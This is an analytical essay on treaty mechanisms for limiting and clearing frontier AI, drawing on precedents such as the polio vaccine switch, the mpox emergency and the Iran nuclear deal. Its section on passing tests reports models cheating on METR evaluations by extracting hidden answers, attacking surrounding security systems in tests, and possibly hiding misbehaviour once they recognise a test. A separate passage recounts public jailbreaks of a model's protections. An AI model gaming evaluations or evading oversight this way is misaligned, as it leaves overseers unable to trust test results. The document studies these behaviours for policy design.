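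A vote in June let the OPCW name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The mission itself could only establish whether an attack had happened, but its finding could now lead to a formal accusation.

The final report, released on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical containing chlorine had been used as a weapon. In May a website critical of Western policy on Syria published an OPCW inspector's internal assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. He thought it more likely that they had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that the attack was staged. A document circulated by the United Nations (2020) summarizes a dissenting inspector's statement that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred". *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) describes claims by another dissenter, known only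 as "Alex", that managers had kept some inspectors out of the investigation and obstructed their attempts to raise concerns. Alex made these claims only through sympathetic third parties.

The OPCW replied in February 2020 with its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality*. The report, which drew on interviews with 29 people, concluded that two former inspectors, both of whom refused to cooperate, had deliberately disclosed confidential information. It did not establish who had given the assessment to the website.

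According to the inquiry, Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, had only a minor supporting role. He did not see all the witness interviews, laboratory results and outside engineering studies, and he had enlisted university professors against his team leader's instructions. Inspector B belonged to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus, because he had not completed the training for field work. He raised concerns about a draft of the interim report, then agreed in writing to the version released in July 2018. He left the OPCW the next month, before the mission had done most of its analysis.

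These are good reasons to give the final report more weight than the leaked assessment. The mission had also consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. In January 2023 the team set up after the June 2018 vote reported that its own investigation had found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

But the inquiry examined who had broken confidentiality, not the dissenters' main complaint. It left open whether managers had suppressed evidence and whose engineering was better. It was also internal. The Director-General chose his own deputy, Odette Melono, to lead it with help from two outside investigators, as she told the member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020). The charge of pressure was therefore neither proved nor properly tested.

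Syria made use of the dispute in April 2020, when its mission sent the OPCW questions about the inquiry and asked it to answer them and publish them on its website, according to a note released by the OPCW (2020). *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, a partisan paper that takes the dissenters' side, made the more useful request that the OPCW publish the outside engineers' assessments, which would have let other engineers check them. An AI panel should expect similar disputes, and could reduce the temptation to leak by letting any assessor attach a signed technical dissent to the report.

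### Override: the vote on ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, through which governments set international food standards, spent several years debating how much of it meat could safely contain. An independent committee of experts found that residues at the proposed limits would not affect human health, but the Commission failed to adopt those limits in 2011, which annoyed the American officials quoted by USTR (2011), the US trade office.

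In July 2012 the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The experts' advice prevailed, but the vote would have tied if one supporter had switched sides. Under a two-thirds rule, the limits would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast and fallen 22 short. The whaling commission came closer to overriding its scientists completely when it accepted their method for setting catch limits but never used it.

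Much of the opposition was about trade. Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* explains that an international limit would make it easier for the United States to challenge import bans at the World Trade Organization. The European Union had banned growth promoters, and meat from animals treated with them, since 1996. It voted against the limits, as did China, India and Russia, according to the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012).

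The EU also had a scientific argument. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cites the EU food safety authority's conclusion that there was too little data to propose any limit, so nobody could rule out a risk to health. The vote was therefore partly a choice between two expert bodies that demanded different amounts of evidence. A state could likewise cite its national institute to reject an AI panel's finding, and might do so sincerely.

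Codex adopts dozens of standards by consensus every year, and votes this close are rare. That record is reassuring about findings with little at stake, but it is a poor guide to how governments would treat a finding on superintelligence, because Codex's members fought hardest over a standard that threatened their trade policies. They were also still holding up limits for rBST, a growth hormone for dairy cows, according to the USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012).

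Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the US Food and Drug Administration went against roughly a fifth of the votes its advisory committees took from 2008 to 2015. In most of those cases, the agency was more restrictive than the committees had advised. Overrides in that direction are less worrying to anyone who fears wrongful clearance most. But the agency's caution would not necessarily carry over to a board of states. A drug regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, whereas a government with a leading AI company has a strong interest in approval.

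### Honest error: the polio vaccine switch

The closest precedent for a wrongful clearance by an expert panel involves the polio vaccine. The oral vaccine used in most countries contained weakened live viruses of all three polio types. Wild type 2 virus had disappeared, but the type 2 virus in the vaccine still paralyzed a small number of children and sometimes caused outbreaks. Over two weeks in April 2016, in what became known as the switch, 155 countries and territories replaced this vaccine with one that left out type 2.

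The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) had set conditions for the switch. Countries had to be free of persistent type 2 outbreaks for at least six months, and five readiness criteria had to be met. These included adding at least one dose of injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, to routine immunization and building a stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks.

In September 2015 the polio working group of the WHO's vaccine advisers unanimously recommended going ahead "despite the readiness criteria not being met in full", because its members saw no critical gaps, according to WHO's *Report of the SAGE Polio Working Group Meeting* (2015). The full advisory group, known as SAGE, confirmed the date in October but warned that injected vaccine was scarce and that outbreaks in Guinea and South Sudan still had to be stopped, according to GPEI's *SAGE confirms global polio vaccine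 switch date as April 2016* (2015).

*Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) concluded that "the switch was a failure". In the eight years that followed, type 2 virus descended from the vaccine paralyzed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 in 15 countries between January 2010 and the switch. GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks. The evaluators judged that six of the ten triggers and prerequisites they checked had not been met.

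| Condition | The working group in 2015 | The evaluators in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No persistent outbreaks | "Probably" stopped | At least three outbreaks were spreading undetected |
| Injected vaccine in every country | 11 countries would be late | 20 countries were late, and only about half the required doses were available |
| Stockpile for outbreaks | 50 million doses bought, 50 million more under negotiation | 519 million doses secured, mostly in bulk, against 750 million first planned |
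| Ability to stop outbreaks | 11 of 12 recent outbreaks stopped within six months | Failure to stop outbreaks was the main cause of the disaster |

The tenfold rise in cases overstates the harm, because keeping the old vaccine would also have paralyzed children. The working group expected a year's delay to cause 100 to 200 cases in vaccinated children and their contacts, and earlier outbreaks had added about 50 a year. At those rates, eight more years of the old vaccine would have caused roughly 1,200 to 2,000 cases. That is still well below 3,300, but the working group's decision is easier to understand as a choice between a certain harm from keeping the old vaccine and an uncertain one from stopping its use.

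The last row of the table describes an avoidable mistake. The 12 outbreaks did not include those in Nigeria and Pakistan, the two countries where type 2 outbreaks had persisted. After the switch, Pakistan stopped its first outbreak quickly, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not, and the virus spread from them to neighboring countries. An AI panel could make the same mistake if it judged a control method by its success on the systems that were easiest to control.

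Forecasts of immunity were also too optimistic. Modeling by Blake and colleagues, which informed SAGE's endorsement, predicted that type 2 immunity in Nigeria and Pakistan would improve by April 2016, though its forecasts for some districts were very uncertain. Molodecky and Sutter found that national estimates had been too high and had obscured areas where many children were unprotected.

The procedure favored going ahead, because SAGE had said in April 2015 it would consider a delay only if the working group reported a high risk of persistent outbreaks. Doubts about vaccine supplies were not enough. PAHO's *Regional Polio Meeting* (2015) noted that once SAGE confirmed the dates "the decision is irrevocable". The working group also feared that a delay would damage the program's credibility with countries and donors. Nobody is known to have told its members what to conclude, but that fear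 is a mild form of pressure. Members of an AI panel would probably feel it more strongly after a company had spent billions of dollars preparing to train a system.

The decision looked right for the first two years, when only four countries had infections. Then annual cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. GPEI had no agreed definition of failure and no backup plan, and it could hardly bring back the old vaccine because manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk.

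For the next withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter recommend defining success and failure in advance, reviewing progress every three months and having a group of critics write a "plan B". They also suggest going region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. An AI panel could follow most of this advice, but not the suggestion to go region by region, because a superintelligence that escaped control in one country would endanger every country.

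### A split panel: the mpox emergency

In 2022 the WHO had to act on monkeypox when its experts could not agree, unlike in the polio case, where the experts agreed and were wrong. The WHO's Director-General may declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts. *Monkeypox as a PHEIC* (Wenham and Eccleston-Turner, 2022) sets out the legal test. The outbreak must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries by spreading internationally and potentially require a coordinated response.

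In June 2022 the committee decided by consensus that the spread of mpox did not meet that test. It met again on 21 July and could not agree. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. According to GDN Online, he told reporters that nine members had opposed the declaration and six had supported it, and that he had to act as a tie-breaker.

The committee split nine to six against declaring an emergency. If it had decided by majority vote, its advice would have been not to declare one, and Tedros would have overridden it. The WHO's position was that without a consensus the committee had given no advice. The distinction confused even specialist reporters. *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (Kupferschmidt) carries a clarification that an earlier headline was wrong to describe Tedros as having "rejected" the committee's advice.

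Clare Wenham, an expert on global health policy, told Kupferschmidt that the outbreak had clearly met the legal criteria and that the committee's failure to agree showed how inconsistent the process was. If she is right about the criteria, the nine members were probably also weighing something else, such as whether a declaration would do any good. A member of an AI panel might likewise believe that a system met the safety condition but vote against clearance for fear of what a rival government would do next.

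Tedros chose the more cautious course and could reverse it, as the WHO did when it ended the emergency on 11 May 2023. An official who cleared a superintelligence over the objections of nine experts out of 15 might be unable to reverse that decision. A treaty could let its director keep or impose a restriction when the panel is split, but never lift one. It should also specify whether a nine-to-six vote counts as advice.

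### How well the safeguards work

Fixed terms are meant to protect experts from dismissal when they reach an unwelcome conclusion, but none of the five cases tests whether they do. The cases do show a drawback of turnover. Inspector B left the OPCW before most of the Douma analysis, and senior posts in the polio program changed hands during the critical phase of the switch. Long, non-renewable terms would free experts from worrying about reappointment, and members could stay on to finish any case they had begun.

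The evidence on disclosing interests is stronger but discouraging. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of members of the US drug regulator's advisory committees. Members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review were more likely to vote for it. Those with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. Disclosing these ties to the agency had not removed their effect. Barring people whose only tie is to the applicant would probably do more than disclosure.

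Readers know to question the independence of the polio evaluation only because an annex discloses the past roles of Sutter and Molodecky. Sutter had been responsible for polio vaccine policy at the WHO, including the switch, and Molodecky had produced immunity estimates used in the decision. They still called the switch a failure, which counts in their favor. But they put most of the blame on the response to outbreaks afterwards and less on the decision to proceed. They may well be right, since some countries did stop their outbreaks, but evaluators who had played no part in the decision would have been more convincing on that point.

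Publishing reasons did not prevent the polio error either, but it made the error traceable. The 2015 report shows that the working group knew the criteria were unmet and explains why its members went ahead. Publishing drafts can help too. The draft evaluation released by GPEI (2024) blamed the "inability or unwillingness" of the program's leaders to recognize the problem, and the final version mentions only inability. Roberts had already reported the draft's harsher language in *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*. The change may have been a fair correction, since unwillingness is hard to prove, but outsiders can see that it was made.

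If votes are published by name, a government can see how its nationals voted and punish them. A panel could instead publish its vote count and all its reasons, including dissents, without names. That would have addressed most of the complaints about Douma, although colleagues can often guess who wrote what. None of these cases shows whether anonymity makes experts bolder or merely less careful.

Choosing members by lottery would stop governments from picking sympathetic ones, but it would reproduce any bias in the pool. Suppose a treaty requires nine members to be drawn at random from a long list of qualified experts. If 30% of the listed experts have ties to AI developers, there is about a 10% chance that experts with such ties will form a majority of the panel. If 60% do, the chance is about 73%. None of the five panels was chosen this way, so the case for a lottery rests on reasoning alone.

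Selection by rival states has a precedent in the smallpox commissions, which included experts from countries at risk of importing the disease. This approach worked when every country wanted the same outcome. If the United States and China each appointed half of an AI panel, the members might vote as their governments wished. A better method would be to let each government strike names, perhaps ten each from a common list of 30, and fill the nine seats by lottery from the rest. Neither government could then place an ally on the panel, though both would probably remove the experts with the clearest views, who might also be the best informed.

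### Conflicts of interest among AI experts

The smallpox campaign could find virologists who had no stake in whether a country passed. An AI panel would have more trouble finding such experts, because a large share of the people who understand the most advanced systems work or used to work for the companies that build them, and many own stock in those companies. A researcher with $5 million in a company's stock would gain $1 million if clearance raised the price by 20%. Academics can have a weaker version of the same interest if they rely on the companies for grants, computing power or access to models, since they then have a reason not to offend them.

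Evidence from drug committees suggests choosing experts with ties to several companies, because the companies' interests might cancel out. That could work when one laboratory wants permission for one training run, because its competitors would lose if it succeeded. It would not work for a decision on whether to end a ban on superintelligence, since every leading developer might gain. An expert with ties to five companies could then be more biased than an expert with ties to one.

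Excluding everyone with industry ties would remove much of the relevant knowledge and could bias the panel against clearance. Some of the best-known independent experts have signed calls for a ban, and others work for organizations whose donors are worried about AI. A belief based on evidence is different from a financial stake, and signing the Statement on Superintelligence should not disqualify anyone. But a researcher who has warned for ten years that nobody can control such a system would find it embarrassing to certify otherwise. Governments that want clearance would point this out, with some justification.

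One solution is to separate giving evidence from voting. Staff of the WHO's smallpox program helped gather the evidence and draft the final report, but the commission's members signed the certificate. Developers' employees could similarly explain their systems, answer the panel's questions and criticize its draft without voting. Voting members would sell their shares, accept no money from developers during their terms and agree not to work for an applicant for several years afterwards. They would have to be paid well, because the treaty would be asking them to give up high industry salaries.

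If too few people accepted those terms, the panel could admit some members with industry ties and limit their influence. On a panel of nine with three such members, clearance might require six votes, including at least four from the six independent members. The three could then contribute what they knew but could not clear a system without the support of most independent members.

These rules would reduce bias but do little to prevent honest mistakes. Experts who trained in the same few laboratories may trust the same tests even after they have sold their shares. A treaty could pay for independent research groups with their own computing power and testing methods. The funding would have to start years before the first request for clearance, because training the experts would take that long.

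## How much discretion the judges can be given

The less a ruling depends on judgement, the less it matters who the judges are. Supporters of fixed tests would therefore define the safety condition as something inspectors can measure, and the restriction would ease as soon as the measurement met the agreed standard. Governments would bargain over the test once, before anyone knew which company or country would apply first. After that, no state could hold up a clearance to win a trade concession, and no friendly board could approve a laboratory that had failed the test. Developers would also know what they had to achieve, which would give them a reason to invest in it.

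### The checklist that lifted sanctions on Iran

The best precedent is the nuclear deal of July 2015, which listed what Iran had to do to get relief from UN sanctions. Among other steps, Iran had to remove most of its centrifuges, cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and disable the core of its Arak reactor, whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium suitable for weapons. Under Resolution 2231, the earlier sanctions resolutions would end once the Security Council received an IAEA report confirming these steps. The report came on 16 January 2016, and the requirements of all the earlier resolutions ended that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The Council did not have to vote again, so no permanent member could use its veto to keep the sanctions in place.

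This worked partly because inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium. The list covered only Iran's actions, so they did not have to judge its intentions. Nor did they have to settle the harder question of Iran's past weapons research before sanctions could end, because the IAEA's Board had closed it in a separate resolution a month earlier. It also helped that all the parties wanted the deal to start, and that snapback gave them a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its promises.

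Compliance became a matter of judgement again once the parties fell out. In July 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had exceeded the limits on the size and enrichment of its uranium stock. No one disputed the measurements, but snapback required "significant" noncompliance, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, said that none of the remaining parties had found any. Iran argued that the deal allowed it to cut back its commitments because the United States had reimposed sanctions. As the Congressional Research Service explains, each government decided for itself whether the others were complying.

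The United States reimposed its sanctions while official reports from the IAEA, the EU and the other parties still indicated that Iran was complying. A powerful state can therefore take back what it gave, even if an automatic test started the clearance without a vote.

### A proposed yardstick for AI

The newest proposal for a measurable limit comes from the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the *N* tokens that actually came next had probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>*N*</sub>, the model's log-perplexity is

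−(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>), summed over *i* from 1 to *N*.

A lower score means better prediction. A score of 0.7 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

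The score would determine when developers stop. They could continue only after reaching the milestone, which is the actual safety condition, and someone would still have to decide whether they had reached it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

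The score is also open to dispute. Mint's *Explained* lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges: developers calculate perplexity on different texts, the score does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not reflect the gains from letting a model reason step by step, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

Manheim adds that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its scores. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 112 (the sum in the formula, with the minus sign). If one company splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 175, their models score 0.80 and 0.64, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference. An independent body could also supply a common text that no developer had seen.

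Progress that perplexity does not measure would be harder to correct for. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, have similar scores in OpenAI's own data. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz still considers the score highly useful, and it probably is as one warning sign among several.

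### Passing a test without being safe

A test measures something easier to observe than safety, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake will work on whatever the test measures. The model may also work toward passing the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

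| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the first method and fail under the other two. METR considers none of the figures robust. The standard method also gives a model no credit for a long task it cheats on, even if it could have done the work honestly, so cheating may make a model look less capable and help it stay under a treaty's capability limit.

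METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference seems reasonable, but judges could not have used it under a treaty that allowed them to consider only the test result.

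Good results on tests of a model's conduct can also be a cause for concern. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported open misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol. If later models showed much less misbehavior, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and that the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Better training may well explain the improvement, but Astra might also have recognized the temptation as a test. A rule that cleared any model with a perfect record would clear Astra in either case.

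### How quickly a test goes out of date

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI used to measure whether the model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. If a treaty had named the original test, its parties would have had to amend the treaty or rely on a score that no longer meant much.

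Limits on computation also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. To hold capability steady over that period, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to 10<sup>22</sup>, the threshold at which their draft requires only monitoring. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own.

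Their draft tries to slow this by banning research that advances toward superintelligence. Larger permitted runs may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains. An inspector can check a run against the list with little judgement, while experts decide what belongs on it and can update it when the science changes.

### When a fixed rule is worth its cost

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what drivers may do. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive. A rule takes more work to write, since somebody has to settle the right answer before any case arises, but a standard takes more work each time people try to follow it or a court applies it. Rules therefore take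 less work overall when similar cases come up often, and standards take less when cases are rare and varied.

Suppose a detailed test for AI training runs costs $30 million to develop and $100,000 to apply to each request. A general standard costs $2 million to write, but each request then needs a $1.5 million expert inquiry. The test costs $28 million more at the start and saves $1.4 million per request, so it pays for itself after 20 requests. If the test went out of date every year and cost as much to replace, it would need more than 20 requests a year to pay for itself.

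Kaplow's argument favors fixed rules for the many small training runs a treaty would have to process. It favors judgement for the first request to build superintelligence, which would come once and raise questions nobody had answered. Administrative cost alone cannot settle the matter, since a wrongful clearance could do harm far greater than the cost of any inquiry. But an error in a rule affects every case it applies to, and the people who wrote the rule had less evidence than later judges would have.

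### Finke's comparison of exit conditions

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the most direct study of how an AI agreement should end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have limited the computation used in training, and that none of them can switch off another's chips, so a state complies mainly to protect its reputation. Finke calls a condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement permanently a termination condition.

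Finke looked for termination conditions in eight cases: START (which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals), the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None specifies criteria that would end the whole treaty. START, for example, ran for 15 years and could be extended. The treaties mostly regulate how one state can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause of this kind, which covered "extraordinary events". Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore have little precedent for writing termination criteria.

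Finke judges possible conditions by their accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and would weight them in that order. Accuracy is how well a condition shows that the danger has passed, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents try to keep it from being satisfied. Sovereignty is how much control states keep over their own decisions. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the condition holds, and precedent is whether earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

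| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
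| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

According to Finke, more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify, because progress in research or in society's ability to cope is hard to establish beyond dispute. Preparedness, which covers both kinds of progress, is the only condition graded high for accuracy, and it is not graded high for verifiability. The grades are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and some are debatable. For example, the absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, but a low one might fit Finke's reasoning better. Finke warns that somebody could stage incidents to keep the restrictions, and doubts that an incident-free period under a ban would show what happens without one.

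A council of experts could judge preparedness. Finke considers asking it how likely AI is to cause human extinction over a period such as 25 years, with and without the agreement. That question comes closest to what governments want to know, but it would give the council a great deal of power. One government might care more about mass unemployment than about AI escaping control, or all of them might accept more risk than the council would. States that foresaw such disagreements would be less willing to join.

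Narrower questions would leave more of the value judgements with governments. The treaty could list technical problems for researchers to solve, much as mathematicians have listed unsolved problems. It might ask for mathematical proof that a system meets certain safety requirements, or for a complete explanation of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. Finke recommends none of these in particular and considers none sufficient alone.

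One of Finke's examples shows how misleading a narrower test can be. Developers paid testers to look for a way around a model's protections that would produce harmful answers to all ten test questions. The testers spent about 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that required 3,000 hours of testing would have cleared the model before the public challenge began.

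Finke recommends postponing the choice. The compute limit would apply for five years while a new organization worked out conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

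Postponement lets governments learn from five years of restrictions before they commit themselves. Members of the Vienna Convention similarly agreed to study the ozone layer before they accepted binding limits under the Montreal Protocol. Finke's proposal for AI imposes limits first, which makes sense when the danger is growing quickly.

The proposal is weakest after five years, when the restrictions end unless they are extended. Finke wants every party to agree to the conditions but suggests that a chosen subset could decide if unanimity looked too difficult. He does not specify how many parties would have to agree to an extension. If the 32 NATO members and China all had to, and each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, an extension would have only about an 18% chance of passing. The restrictions could then end because governments had failed to agree on when lifting them would be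 safe. Letting a simple majority extend the limit would greatly reduce that danger.

Scher and colleagues also think a five-year pause might be too short to solve the technical problem, though it might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race.

### The conditions in the draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions for lifting restrictions. Each contains something inspectors could count and something they would have to judge.

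| Suggested condition | What inspectors could count | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A "strong" alignment research field with a "years-long" record of success | Years of work and problems solved | Whether those problems resemble the ones superintelligence would pose |
| An "established consensus" that the alignment methods work | Answers to a survey | Whom to ask and how many must agree |
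| "Strong" controls on misuse and proliferation | Known incidents and missing chips | Whether few incidents mean good controls or poor detection |
| A globally monitored AI project that acts with "due caution" | Whether the project exists and admits inspectors | How much caution is due |

Governments might add conditions on unemployment, concentration of power and international stability. These would need even more judgement, because states disagree about what a good result would look like. For example, a country might not see a large shift of power toward itself as a problem.

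Numbers could replace some of the vague words. "Years-long" might become "seven years", and "consensus" might mean that 80% of a named group of researchers agree. Each number would make the ruling easier to predict, but not necessarily more accurate. Eighty percent of researchers could agree that a method works on existing models without knowing whether it would work on a much stronger one.

Superintelligence is hard to identify before it exists, so the draft by Scher and colleagues presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build it. Inspectors need to prove only the excess computation. A clearance procedure could similarly presume that a system is dangerous until the applicant has supplied all the required evidence. The judges would then have no discretion to excuse a missing test, though they would still have to interpret the results.

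### How developers judge their own thresholds

AI companies already apply written thresholds to their own models, and doing so takes considerable judgement. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but the policy does not define "many". A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

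On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level, after experts had watched the model break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI therefore inferred from only a few detailed demonstrations that Astra could compromise "many" systems.

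The inference was cautious, and acting before it had proof was sensible. But in the same announcement, OpenAI also ruled that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were supposed to catch what got through. There was no fixed threshold for deciding whether this was enough. OpenAI released the model two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

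The first ruling went against the company's commercial interest and the second went in its favor. A treaty could immediately accept a developer's finding that its own model is dangerous, but require outside confirmation of a finding that the model is safe. Those outside evaluators would need more independence than they usually have now. OpenAI, for example, had the right to review METR's statement on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

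Anthropic abandoned its fixed trigger. Under its earlier policy, it would have stopped training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company thought some commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk of its models.

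Critics of fixed tests can point out that Anthropic abandoned a clear trigger once it found the trigger too burdensome. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. But this is weaker evidence against a fixed trigger in a treaty, because a treaty would also bind competitors and no company could rewrite it alone. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026. According to Anthropic, one of them let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This modestly limits the company's discretion, though the company can presumably change the policy again.

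Anthropic has since adopted a simpler fixed rule. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November the company announced a trial in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anyone with access to the company's records could check that it had waited 14 days. Deciding which models advance the state of the art takes some judgement, and the wait does not make a model safer unless somebody uses the time to look for problems. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each new threshold. Somebody would also have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

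### Dividing the decision

A treaty can combine the three approaches by using each for the questions it handles best. Fixed text suits matters that inspectors can measure and that will not change much. Experts should handle questions of fact that depend on changing science, and governments should decide how much risk to accept.

| Question | Who decides | Limit on discretion |
|---|---|---|
| How to count training computation | Treaty text | Changes need an amendment |
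| The largest increase in one step | Treaty text | Neither experts nor states can exceed it |
| Which tests to use, and whether the results are valid | Expert panel | Published criteria and a yearly review |
| How likely a serious failure is | Expert panel | Written reasons, with dissents |
| How much risk is acceptable | States, before any request | A figure in the treaty |
| Whether to raise the limit | Board of states | Only after a favorable expert finding |
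| Whether to suspend a clearance | Director-General or panel | Immediate, with reasons published afterwards |
| Whether to end the ban on superintelligence | A wider vote of the parties | Highest majority and full expert review |

The applicant should carry the burden of proof, because it knows the most about its system and has the most to gain from hiding problems. The panel and the board should meet deadlines and give written reasons, and the restriction should stay in place if they miss a deadline.

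Reversing a clearance should be easier than granting one. If ten of 15 states must agree to raise a limit, one official should be able to suspend the increase when a specified warning sign appears, and lifting the suspension should take ten votes. This makes wrongful refusals more common, because officials will sometimes react to false alarms. A few weeks' delay is acceptable when the alternative might be a model that nobody can recall.

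### A request to raise the limit

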